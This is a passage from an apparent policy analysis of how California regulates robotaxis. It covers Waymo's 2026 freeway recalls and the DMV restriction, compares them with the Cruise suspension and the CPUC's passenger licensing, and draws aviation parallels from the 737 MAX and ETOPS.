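On 8 June the company decided to recall all 3,871 of its cars that could drive on freeways without a driver. It owned every one of them, so the recall was a software update. In the first version of its report, filed with NHTSA on 17 June, Waymo described the remedy only in general terms. The amended version of 2 July was more specific:

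- The cars would recognise freeway construction zones better and give them more weight against other hazards.
- A car that detected it might be in a zone would slow down and respond better to emergency vehicles.
- Staff would do more to keep cars away from planned closures, and could give more remote help to a car that entered one.

Waymo installed the software between 16 and 29 June and began to resume freeway operations on 25 June. Passengers seem to have waited longer. Holt (2026) reported the restart only on 29 July, in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

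### The freeway restriction of November 2026

The repair did not last. Waymo's cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents on freeways between 1 October and 6 November, according to recall documents summarised in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars entered lanes coned off for construction, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), which drew on the same documents.

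These were almost certainly the three cars that entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates this to 5 November, before the update. But KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, published on 17 November, places it in the previous week, which matches the recall documents. If the later date is right, the update failed within three days.

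The DMV also cited an incident that happened on Interstate 280 in San Francisco a day after the Route 101 entry. Highway patrol officers were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them to slow or clear a stretch of road. A Waymo car tried to get past and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Video shows an officer swerving in front of it.

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from running driverless cars on any freeway in California. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction applies to both the deployment permit and the driverless testing permit. The DMV found that Waymo's freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. That finding allowed the DMV to act without 30 days' notice. The public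 did not learn of the order until 17 November.

The restriction will stay until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. It must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain. That requirement goes well beyond the fault the DMV cited as the hazard, so a repair that dealt only with cones would not be enough. The DMV has not announced a timetable or said publicly how much evidence it wants.

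Waymo went further than the order required and took its driverless cars off freeways nationwide. It had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The DMV has no authority in the last three, but a fault in shared software would affect cars in every state. Service on city streets continued everywhere, at more than half a million trips a week. Waymo also kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

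On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls. One concerns closed freeway lanes and the other concerns officers directing traffic by hand, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The second followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo had completed the update for that recall on 6 November. It still had no lasting remedy for the closed lanes on 30 November, when Rivers reported that the recalls appeared to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Its interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

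### Whether the earlier restriction worked

Waymo's pause in May kept its cars off the freeways, so they could not drive into freeway construction zones while it lasted. The problem returned after Waymo lifted the pause, which suggests that the weak point was the decision to lift it.

Waymo appears to have made that decision largely by itself. The recall report attributes the restrictions to the company's safety committee. The DMV's spokesman mentioned "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after the May incidents, but KQED does not report him saying who imposed them. Federal recall law requires a company to report a safety defect and remedy it, but NHTSA does not normally approve the remedy first. TechSpot's *Waymo pulls driverless cars from highways nationwide after California ban* reports that the November order, by contrast, requires Waymo to submit its next fix for review before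 the cars can return to California's freeways.

The autumn figures give an idea of how much evidence a reviewer would need. Eight incidents in the 37 days from 1 October to 6 November is about 0.22 a day. If an update changed nothing, and incidents were independent, the chance of a clean record over *t* days would be

*e*^(−0.22*t*)

If the incident rate had not changed, the chance of seeing no incidents would fall to 5% after about 14 days. So Waymo would need two weeks without an incident, with the same fleet on the same roads, to show with 95% confidence that an update had reduced the rate at all. Showing a nine-tenths reduction would take about 20 weeks without one. The real figures would be higher because the incidents are not independent. For example, three cars entered the closure on Route 101.

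Driverless cars cannot collect this evidence in California while the restriction lasts, but Waymo can stage closures on a test track, replay recorded ones in simulation, and drive past real ones with a specialist at the wheel. If the specialist takes over early, Waymo would have to simulate what the car would have done next. If the DMV had also banned supervised testing, Waymo could not collect any new evidence on public freeways.

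A separate federal inquiry is another reason to ask for results instead of a description of the repair. In November NHTSA opened a query into Waymo cars that had passed stopped school buses. According to Claims Journal, investigators want to know whether an update from late 2025 failed to stop this, since most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. The construction-zone failures also continued after Waymo had announced a repair.

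### Why Cruise lost more than Waymo

| | Cruise, October 2023 | Waymo, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | A car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet | Cars entered closed freeway lanes, and one tried to pass a traffic break |
| Injuries | One pedestrian, seriously hurt | None in the incidents the DMV cited |
| Earlier limit | Fleet cap, at the DMV's request | Freeway pause, by Waymo's own committee |
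| Did the DMV allege misrepresentation? | Yes | Not in its public statement |
| What the DMV withdrew | All driverless operation | Driverless operation on freeways |
| What remained | Testing with a safety driver | Driverless city service; testing with a safety driver |
| Time from the last incident to the order | 22 days | About 1 day |

Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging was one of the two grounds for suspending each permit. Concealment should lead to a broader sanction because a regulator has to know where the danger lies to impose a narrow restriction. The California DMV knew that Waymo's cars were entering closed freeway lanes, so it could remove the freeways and leave the rest. It relies heavily on companies for this knowledge. When a company leaves out part of a collision, it may have withheld other things too, and the regulator can no longer be confident that any partial limit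 covers the danger. The DMV made a similar point when it wrote that Cruise's omission "hinders the ability of the department to effectively and timely evaluate" its vehicles.

A broader sanction for concealment is also needed to give companies a reason to report faults. Take the earlier illustration, in which a company loses 20 from a restriction and 100 from a full ban. A company that reports a fault loses 20, while one that hides it loses 100 if the regulator finds out, so a company loses less on average by hiding the fault whenever the chance of discovery is below 20%. If the penalty for concealment were also 20, hiding would be the better choice unless discovery was certain. In Cruise's case, the DMV learned the truth from another agency, which regulators can't count on.

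Still, concealment does not explain the whole difference in outcome, because the cases differed in too many other ways. A pedestrian was seriously injured in the Cruise case, while Waymo's involved no serious injuries. Cruise's fault could have appeared on any street at any hour, so restricting where or when its cars drove would not have removed it. The 2023 rules also did not expressly allow the DMV to impose narrower restrictions, a power it used in 2026. The DMV might well have suspended Cruise even if it had seen the whole video on 3 October, because the cars' unsafe performance was sufficient grounds on its own.

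The DMV moved much faster against Waymo. This fits Ayres and Braithwaite's argument that regulators use small penalties more readily than large ones. But the DMV spent part of the 22 days in Cruise's case waiting for footage, and it had known about Waymo's problem with construction zones since the spring. Although the freeway order was the smaller penalty, Philip Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, thought it was more forceful than regulators' usual treatment of the industry, TechSpot reported.

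### A good record and a narrow hazard

Potter notes that Waymo claims 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reported that the figure comes from an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo (2025) set out the company's method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They counted the crashes that Waymo must report to NHTSA, whoever was at fault, and divided them by the miles driven with nobody at the wheel. For the human rate, they used police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same cities. They gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most and raised the rate to allow for crashes that nobody reports to the police.

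That last adjustment favours Waymo, but it cannot account for most of the difference. NHTSA has estimated that about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. If the 82% figure includes a correction of that size, removing it would still leave a reduction of about 74%. The record is therefore good evidence that Waymo's cars, across all their driving, injure fewer people than human drivers would. It is weaker evidence about deaths. At the average human rate that Kalra and Paddock used, only about three deaths would be expected in 270 million miles, which is too few for a precise comparison.

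It is also weak evidence about freeways. The 2025 comparison covered only surface streets. Even if Waymo has since added freeway driving to the data, they can include only about six months of public freeway service, because Waymo opened freeways to the public in November 2025 and paused that service in May 2026.

An average can easily hide a dangerous minority of miles. Suppose that a fleet drives 5% of its miles on freeways, where it causes twice as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers, and that it causes 90% fewer everywhere else. If the human rate is the same on both kinds of road, the fleet's overall rate relative to human drivers is

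0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.195

Waymo could truthfully report about 80% fewer injury crashes overall even if its cars were twice as dangerous as human drivers on freeways. Nothing suggests that its true freeway rate is that high. A separate freeway comparison could rule out that possibility, which the overall figure cannot do.

Waymo responded to the order by saying that nobody had been hurt and nothing had been hit (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). This is only partly reassuring. The November recall documents list 11 incidents without a collision, but if the incidents were independent, the chance of a collision in each one could still be as high as about 24% (the 95% upper bound). A collision could also be severe, because a car at 65 miles per hour carries almost seven times the energy it does at 25. Matthew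 Wansley, a law professor who studies self-driving technology, told the New York Times that at highway speeds "the margin for error is a lot lower".

The restriction could cause more injuries than it prevents if Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways too, because some passengers who can no longer take a Waymo there will drive themselves. Settling this would require knowing Waymo's injury rate on freeways and how often human drivers enter closed lanes. Without those figures, the restriction is easier to defend than a general ban would be, since many passengers can make the same trip more slowly by Waymo on surface streets, where the evidence for its safety is strongest. The restriction also protects construction workers, who never chose to take part in the service.

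A good overall record should therefore affect the scope of a restriction more than the DMV's decision to impose one. Waymo's record strongly supported leaving its city service running, but did little to justify keeping its cars on freeways after repeated failures there. Questions also remain about city driving. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are both investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. If the school-bus inquiry finds that the fault persists, the DMV could treat it as it treated the freeways, for example by keeping driverless cars away from school routes at the start and end of the school day.

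## California's second licence, for carrying passengers

A DMV permit allows a company to run driverless cars on the road but not to sell rides in them. To sell rides, the company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), whose five commissioners regulate utilities and firms that carry passengers for payment. The CPUC treats a robotaxi company as a charter-party carrier, the legal category that also covers limousine firms. The company must hold a charter permit and then qualify for one of four programmes.

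| CPUC programme | Safety driver in the car? | May it charge fares? | DMV permit it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with a driver | Yes | No | Testing with a safety driver |
| Driverless pilot | No | No | Driverless testing |
| Deployment with a driver | Yes | Yes | Deployment |
| Driverless deployment | No | Yes | Deployment |

The two pilots date from 2018. The CPUC added the paid programmes in its *Decision Authorizing Deployment of Drivered and Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service* (2020).

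### What the CPUC reviews

The 2020 decision divided responsibility for safety between the two agencies. The DMV judges whether the car can drive safely, and the CPUC concentrates on the people riding in it. A company that wants to charge for driverless rides must give the CPUC a Passenger Safety Plan. The plan explains how the company will deal with hostile people inside or outside the car, help passengers find the right car and get out safely, answer them during a ride, and handle complaints. If strangers share rides, it must also cover assault and harassment. All these measures have to work for disabled passengers.

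A taxi driver does these jobs without a written plan. A driver would notice a child travelling alone or a passenger who had collapsed, but a car might drive perfectly and still not detect either.

The company submits its plan in an advice letter, a format the CPUC borrowed from its rules for utilities. A first application for driverless deployment is a "Tier 3" letter, which the commissioners vote on. Later changes that would "materially affect the approaches" in the plan, such as a larger operating area, need a "Tier 2" letter, which staff can approve themselves. Staff decide only whether the change falls within what the commissioners have already authorised, so they have little room to refuse a company that has met the written requirements.

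### One expansion through both agencies

On 21 November 2025 the DMV approved a much larger operating area for Waymo and a new vehicle, the Ojai. The area covers the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento, and Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*). Waymo sent its Tier 2 letter to the CPUC on 28 January 2026.

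Anyone may protest against an advice letter within 20 days. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records 29 responses in support, including several from organisations for blind people, cyclists and local businesses. The two protests came from San Diego's Metropolitan Transit System (MTS), which runs buses and trolleys and regulates taxis, and from its taxicab committee. CPUC staff ruled every objection out of scope.

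| Objection | Why staff ruled it out |
|---|---|
| Stalled cars could block streets and trolley tracks | Safe operation on public roads is the DMV's responsibility |
| Robotaxis will cost taxi drivers and small firms their livelihoods | Competition is a matter of general policy, which belongs in the CPUC's rulemaking |
| Cities should have a say in whether the service comes | Local control is also a matter for the rulemaking |

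Under the CPUC's rules, a protest can point to errors or omissions in the letter, but it can't reopen a policy that the commissioners have settled. Neither protest argued that Waymo's safety plan was incomplete.

The trolley objection deserved a fuller answer. MTS cited a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 as an example of the disruption it feared. Staff referred the issue to the DMV, which had approved the area before the CPUC invited protests. The DMV's test is also poorly suited to the objection, because it covers the risk of accident, injury and death, and a car stuck across a trolley track might stop the line without hurting anyone.

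Staff did look at something similar. On 1 May they asked Waymo how it kept children from riding alone and how it protected riders during "operational disruptions". Waymo's answer on 15 May covered the safety of the wider public as well as its riders. Staff approved the expansion on 14 August, 266 days after the DMV had.

| What Waymo applied for | DMV approval to CPUC filing | CPUC filing to CPUC approval |
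|---|---|---|
| First paid driverless service, in San Francisco (2022–23) | 33 days | 241 days |
| Parts of Los Angeles and the Peninsula (2024) | 8 days | 42 days |
| More of the Peninsula and San José (2025) | 9 days | 54 days |
| Rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento, Southern California (2025–26) | 68 days | 198 days |

The second licence need not be slow, since staff approved the 2024 and 2025 expansions in under two months. In 2026 they took 93 days to ask their questions and another 91 after Waymo answered. The delay probably held up service in only part of the new area. Maxwell reports that Waymo planned to expand gradually, starting with San Diego, so it would not have served the whole area in January anyway.

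### Getting passenger authority back

If the DMV suspends or revokes a company's permit, the company's CPUC authority stops automatically. Under the 2018 rules, pilot service can resume only after the CPUC decides that it is safe. Under the 2020 rules, the authority for paid service cannot return until the DMV has reinstated its own permit, but the rules don't specify whether it then returns automatically or the CPUC has to restore it. This question never arose for Cruise, because the DMV never reinstated its driverless permits.

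The companies, cities and unions had disagreed about who should decide. On 4 September 2026, Commissioner Matthew Baker proposed an answer in a draft ruling, the CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026).

| Party | Position on reinstatement |
|---|---|
| Waymo | Staff should decide for all four programmes, once the company shows that it has resolved the specific problem |
| Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company | Automatic if the suspension had nothing to do with passenger safety; staff for isolated incidents in paid service; commissioners for systemic problems |
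| Volkswagen | DMV approval, an updated safety plan and an acknowledgement from staff |
| San Francisco's transport agency and airport | Commissioners should decide, except for pilots with a driver where the suspension involved neither safety nor misleading statements |
| Local branches of the union SEIU | The process should include public input and approval from local agencies |

The draft is closest to Waymo's position. After the DMV reinstates a permit, the company would send the CPUC proof of the reinstatement and show that it has resolved the condition that led to the suspension. Staff could then restore the company's authority. They could refer a case to the commissioners if it raised a new policy question or a serious factual dispute, but would not have to. The company would need a new advice letter only if the fix materially changed its safety plan.

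San Francisco's exception for misleading statements would have been worth keeping, because a second set of decision-makers is most useful when a regulator has reason to doubt what a company tells it. The DMV accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, and under the draft a company in that position could return to paid service without a public vote.

The drafting also has a flaw. The order lets staff reinstate any autonomous vehicle carrier, but the legal conclusion supporting it mentions only the pilot programmes and deployment with a driver, not paid driverless service, which matters most to the companies.

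The draft also covers changes to operating areas. Companies new to the CPUC's programmes must attest to 30 days of operation before they carry passengers, so that the fleet gains experience on California's roads. Los Angeles's transport department wanted to require another 30 days for some changes, such as adding freeways. Waymo and Zoox objected that a company already operating has the necessary experience, and the draft adopts their view.

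That reasoning is weak, because experience on city streets provides little evidence about freeways. But the proposal would have added little to the 25,000 test miles that the DMV already requires for a new type of road. It probably would not have caught Waymo's problem with closed lanes either, because the first incidents in Waymo's recall report happened about five months after the company began offering freeway rides to the public.

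The cities did better on disclosure. Tesla argued that operating areas contain trade secrets, but the draft would make the main details public for driverless pilots and for deployment with a driver. Those details are already public for driverless deployment.

The commissioners could have voted on the draft as early as 8 October, but the CPUC was still adopting the new rules on 30 October, according to KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles*. The draft has no legal effect until the commissioners approve it.

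### When the DMV restricts a permit without suspending it

The automatic link applies to suspension and revocation. The DMV's freeway order against Waymo in November 2026 was neither, so on a plain reading it left Waymo's CPUC authority in place. The result for passengers is much the same, because a company may carry them only within the operating area the DMV allows.

Some other restrictions, such as a cap on fleet size, would not change the operating area. If the DMV ordered a safety driver back into every car, the company would still hold its authority for driverless rides but could not use it. To keep charging fares, it would need the CPUC's separate authority for deployment with a driver.

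The harder problem comes when the DMV lifts a restriction. The CPUC requires a Tier 2 letter before a company carries paying passengers in an expanded operating area. If staff treated Waymo's return to freeways as an expansion, Waymo would have to file a letter and wait. Its last one took 198 days. Under the September draft, a company returning from full suspension might need no letter. A partial restriction could then take longer to undo than a full suspension, which would undermine the case for partial sanctions.

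The better reading is that Waymo would be regaining an area the CPUC had already reviewed. The commissioners could settle this by applying the draft's test for suspensions, so that a company would need a new letter only if its repair changes the safety plan.

### The approvals of August 2023

The CPUC's most contested use of its power came on 10 August 2023, when the commissioners voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo operate in San Francisco at all hours (Fox Business, *San Francisco robotaxi expansion approved by California Public Utilities Commission*). Chambers of commerce and disability advocates supported the companies, and several blind people testified in favour (Los Angeles Times, 2023). The Teamsters (2023), a union that wants human operators in autonomous vehicles, called the ruling irresponsible.

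San Francisco's main complaint was that driverless cars obstructed its streets. In its legal challenge, the city's transport agency, SFMTA, argued that the CPUC had evidence of almost 600 incidents of street interference and neither investigated them nor set any conditions in response. That total is hard to interpret without knowing how many trips the cars made, and it doesn't measure injuries. The CPUC later acknowledged that it did not at the time require detailed reports of cars that stopped when they should have been moving, so it was badly placed to check the total. Its staff had proposed wider reporting on 25 May 2023, 11 weeks before the vote. The commissioners adopted a version of the proposal in November 2024, in the *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles*.

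The commissioners could have limited the size of Waymo's fleet when they approved its service, but they did not, and the DMV's conditions set no limit either. Eight days after the vote, the DMV asked Cruise to run a smaller fleet. The CPUC had approved both companies on the same day, so its review did little to distinguish Waymo from a company whose driverless permits the DMV suspended within three months.

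San Francisco asked the CPUC to reconsider its approval of Waymo's service, was refused, and went to court in December 2023. The CPUC's September draft reports that the approval has withstood the challenge. That settles whether the CPUC acted lawfully, but not whether it was wise to approve the service without further conditions.

Los Angeles also failed when it challenged Waymo's 2024 expansion. It argued that an advice letter was too simple a procedure for such a controversial service, and that the CPUC should have waited for San Francisco's lawsuit and a federal investigation. In its *Order Denying Rehearing of Resolution TL-19150* (2024), the CPUC replied that its 2020 decision had already considered road safety for the whole state, and that neither the DMV nor NHTSA had withdrawn Waymo's permission to drive. This reasoning is legally coherent, but it relies on a policy judgement made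 when there was little evidence. The CPUC itself later said that driverless operation in California was "very limited" when it created the programmes.

### Local control

Many cities want local control over autonomous vehicles, which neither agency gives them. San Diego's city council called for it in September 2026, according to *City Council Passes Resolution Calling for Local Control Over Autonomous Vehicles* (The San Diego Voice & Viewpoint, 2026). Transport officials there renewed the call in November, after the freeway ban and an incident at a trolley station (Murga, 2026, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*).

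In its reply to the San Diego protests, Waymo points out that the CPUC rejected a municipal veto in 2020 to avoid a patchwork of local rules. That concern is reasonable, because Los Angeles County alone has 88 cities, and a refusal by one could block a route between its neighbours. Some local bodies also have mixed motives. MTS, for example, regulates the taxis that would compete with Waymo.

A narrower form of consent can work, as it does at airports. A robotaxi company must get written permission from each airport before it carries passengers there, and San Francisco's airport belongs to the city. Each airport covers a small area with a clear boundary, and a refusal there leaves the rest of the service intact. A similar rule for places such as trolley crossings would meet MTS's most specific concern without letting the agency keep robotaxis out of San Diego.

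The legislature has passed a law that, from 2028, will allow local penalties of up to $10,000 after a robotaxi has obstructed emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). The penalties give companies a reason to clear the way for fire engines, but they don't apply when a car blocks a trolley.

### Whether the second licence adds a check

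The CPUC's licence adds a check on how a company treats its passengers. CPUC staff asked about children riding alone, which mileage and crash data would not show. The process also lets outsiders see an application and respond to it.

The second licence adds very little on road safety, by design. The CPUC approved all four of Waymo's letters, though its review may still have had an effect if Waymo wrote better plans because it expected scrutiny. But a second approval can make the public think that two agencies have examined the driving, when only the DMV has. The R Street Institute's *Robotaxis Make Headway in California* (2026), an opinion piece from a free-market group, calls the state's permitting notoriously slow. The 2026 expansion supports that complaint, although the two before it do not.

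Much of the delay comes from the agencies doing their reviews one after the other. The CPUC could examine a draft safety plan while the DMV examines the car, and make its approval conditional on the DMV's. If the agencies had also invited objections together, before either had decided, MTS could have raised its concerns about the trolley tracks while the DMV could still exclude them from Waymo's operating area.

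## Aviation: type ratings, twin-engine range limits and delegated certification

In California, two agencies license one robotaxi service. In American aviation a single agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), issues many separate permissions that affect the same aircraft, and it can narrow one while leaving the others alone. Three of them rest on quite different kinds of evidence:

- A type rating allows a pilot to fly a particular type of aircraft.
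- A range limit sets how far an aircraft with two engines may fly from an airport where it could land.
- Delegated certification allows a manufacturer's own staff to do some of the FAA's inspections.

### Type ratings and differences training

An American pilot needs a type rating to command any jet, or any other aircraft with a maximum take-off weight above 12,500 pounds (about 5.7 tonnes). The rating is added to the pilot's certificate after the pilot trains on that type of aircraft and passes a flight test, often in a simulator. A captain with 10,000 hours on the Boeing 737 needs a separate rating to command a Boeing 777.

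Manufacturers keep revising their aircraft, so the FAA has to decide whether a new variant is a different type. A Flight Standardization Board, made up of FAA pilots and inspectors, does this by comparing the variant with an aircraft already in service. In one of its tests, pilots who know the existing aircraft fly the new one without extra training. If they can't fly it safely, the variant needs a new type rating. If they can, the two aircraft can share a rating, and the board decides how much training a pilot needs to move between them. The FAA has five levels of this "differences training".

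| Level | Training a pilot must complete |
|---|---|
| A | Reading, for example a bulletin or a revised manual page |
| B | Taught material, such as a computer course or a lecture |
| C | Practice on a device that reproduces particular aircraft systems |
| D | Practice on a device or simulator in which the pilot can fly whole manoeuvres |
| E | Training in a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself, which normally means a new type rating |

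For an airline, moving from a computer course to a simulator is the expensive step. Pilots can take a level B course on a tablet at home, but level D training takes them off the flying schedule and requires scarce simulator time.

### Why Boeing wanted level B for the 737 MAX

Every version of the 737 since the 1960s has shared one type rating. When Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011, it told airlines that their existing 737 pilots would need no simulator training. A US House committee later found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. On Southwest's first order of 150 aircraft, the discount would have totaled $150 million.

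The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. At steep nose-up angles they made the control column feel too light to meet the FAA's standards. To fix this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. In the original design, MCAS worked only in tight, high-speed turns that airline pilots almost never fly. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, including those just after take-off, and let it move the tail about four times as far. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the aircraft's angle.

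The FAA staff who set the training level knew only about the original version, and on that basis they had agreed that Boeing could leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots learned of the change in November 2016 and did not tell those staff. In July 2017 the FAA assigned the MAX level B training and kept it on the existing 737 type rating. The FAA's report did not mention MCAS, and most airline pilots did not know the software existed.

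Other Boeing employees had told the FAA engineers who assessed the aircraft's design that MCAS now worked at low speeds, but the FAA office that decided on training did not have this information. Dividing a review between offices creates the risk that one will lack information the other has, even when both belong to the same regulator.

### The crashes and the criminal case

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused Boeing's MCAS software to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA let the MAX keep flying and ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for switching off the stabilizer trim if it moved on its own. In December, an internal FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software.

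Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Its crew had switched off the tail's motor, as the instructions required, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail back by hand. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after most other regulators had done so.

The FAA first responded to the Lion Air crash by imposing a new condition on pilots, while leaving the dangerous software in use. This could work only if every crew recognised the fault and responded correctly within seconds. No partial restriction like Waymo's freeway ban could have avoided the hazard, because MCAS could activate on any flight soon after take-off. Once the FAA estimated that the fault could destroy several aircraft, it should have grounded the fleet until Boeing had repaired the fault.

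The grounding lasted 20 months. Before the MAX could return in November 2020, Boeing had to make MCAS compare both sensors and act only once each time they detected a steep angle. Pilots also had to train in a simulator, which Boeing had tried to avoid. The MAX kept the common 737 type rating.

The criminal case took longer. In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, then deferred the case in return for about $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines and $500 million of it for victims' families. In March 2022 a jury acquitted Boeing's former chief technical pilot, the only individual charged. In 2024 the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a federal judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the plea deal. Prosecutors then agreed to drop the charge in exchange for about $1.1 billion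 in fines, compensation and safety spending. O'Connor objected to this agreement but dismissed the case in November 2025, and some families asked an appeals court to reverse his decision.

The fine in the 2021 agreement was $243.6 million, the amount Boeing was estimated to have saved by avoiding simulator training. The grounding cost Boeing far more, roughly $20 billion, but it resulted from the crashes. If MCAS had never failed, Boeing would probably have kept the saving.

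O'Connor had found in 2022 that the 346 people would not have died without Boeing's deception. He reasoned that the FAA would have required more training if it had known about the expanded MCAS, and that the pilots would then have been prepared. This is plausible, but simulator training would have helped only if it had included an MCAS failure. The design was also dangerous in itself because one faulty sensor could activate MCAS, and more training would not have changed that.

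### How far a twin-engine aircraft may fly from an airport

A twin-engine airliner can fly safely on one engine, but that engine could also fail before the aircraft lands. The FAA therefore limits how far these aircraft may fly from the nearest adequate airport, measured in minutes of flying on one engine in still air. Flights beyond the basic limit of 60 minutes fall under the rules for extended operations, or ETOPS.

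The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) traces the limit back to 1936, when airlines with twin-engine aircraft had to show that a route had landing fields every 100 miles. The 60-minute limit followed in 1953, and the FAA raised it in steps as jet engines became more reliable.

| Maximum diversion time | First allowed | Experience the airline needed |
|---|---|---|
| 75 minutes | 1977, in the Caribbean | No minimum |
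| 120 minutes | 1985 | 12 months with the same aircraft and engine |
| 180 minutes | 1988 | 12 months of flights under the 120-minute limit |
| 207 minutes | 2000, in the North Pacific | An existing 180-minute approval |
| 240 minutes | 2007, in certain regions | An existing 180-minute approval |
| Over 240 minutes | 2007, between named cities | 24 months at 180 minutes or more, including 12 at 240 |

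The 120-minute step opened routes from the United States to Europe, and the 180-minute step let twin-engine aircraft cross most of the world. ETOPS flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, according to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007).

Each extension needs two approvals. The manufacturer must show that the combination of aircraft and engine is reliable enough, and the airline must show that it can maintain and operate that combination. The airline's 12-month waiting periods are flexible, because the FAA can accept other evidence, such as experience with a related engine or simulated ETOPS flights. Most airlines that applied after the FAA introduced this alternative have used it.

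The FAA's *Appendix P to Part 121* sets extra conditions on the higher limits. An airline with permission to fly more than 180 minutes from an airport must still try to plan routes within 180 minutes. It may use the 207-minute limit only for a particular flight, when weather, volcanic ash or a similar problem has closed the nearer airports, and it must record how often it does so. The cargo hold's fire suppression system must also last for the whole diversion plus 15 minutes, so a 207-minute diversion requires 222 minutes of protection.

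### The engine-shutdown thresholds

The FAA measures engine reliability as the number of in-flight shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, averaged over the previous 12 months. A twin-engine aircraft accumulates two engine-hours for every hour it flies. The rate includes shutdowns on short routes as well as long ones.

The FAA sets separate thresholds for manufacturers and airlines. Its *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* sets the rates that a new aircraft and engine combination must meet across its world fleet. After approval, the manufacturer must work to keep the fleet at or below those rates. The limits for an individual airline are slightly looser, and an airline that exceeds them must review its operations.

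| Maximum diversion time | World-fleet limit | Rate that triggers an airline's review |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | 0.02 |

*In-flight shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours. The 207-minute limit in the North Pacific uses the 180-minute rates.*

If a fleet's rate is between 0.02 and 0.05, the manufacturer can get 120-minute approval only with a list of repairs that should bring the rate down to 0.02. After airlines have made those repairs, 0.02 becomes the fleet's limit.

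The thresholds fall faster than the diversion times rise. Suppose that one engine has already failed at the furthest permitted point. If failures are independent, the chance that the other engine fails before landing is approximately its failure rate per hour multiplied by the hours left to fly:

- 120 minutes: 0.05/1,000 × 2 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000
- 180 minutes: 0.02/1,000 × 3 = 0.00006, or about 1 in 17,000
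- 240 minutes: 0.01/1,000 × 4 = 0.00004, or 1 in 25,000

So a diversion at the 240-minute limit is twice as long as one at the 120-minute limit but carries less than half the risk of losing the second engine.

The chance of losing both engines on a given flight is much smaller, because the first failure is itself rare. A ten-hour flight uses 20 engine-hours. At a rate of 0.02 per 1,000, the chance of a first shutdown is 20 × 0.00002 = 0.0004. Even if the aircraft were three hours from an airport throughout the flight, the chance of losing both engines would be

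0.0004 × 0.00006 = 0.000000024, or about 1 in 42 million

Double failures are too rare for airlines to have shown this by counting them, but airlines can count single shutdowns, which are far more common, and calculate the risk of a double failure from those. A manufacturer normally needs 250,000 engine-hours of service before the FAA will assess its record. At the threshold shutdown rate for 180-minute approval, that much service would produce about five shutdowns. With so few, the true rate could still be as high as 0.042 per 1,000 hours (the 95% upper bound), but five are enough to identify a poor engine. In California, by contrast, a car that injures people at the human average rate would cause about 0.04 injuries in its first 50,000 test miles.

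ETOPS has a further advantage over road testing, because an engine can build up its record on routes close to airports, where a shutdown is seldom dangerous, before any airline flies it across an ocean. That record is much better evidence of how the engine will perform over an ocean than a self-driving car's record in cities is of how it will perform on freeways.

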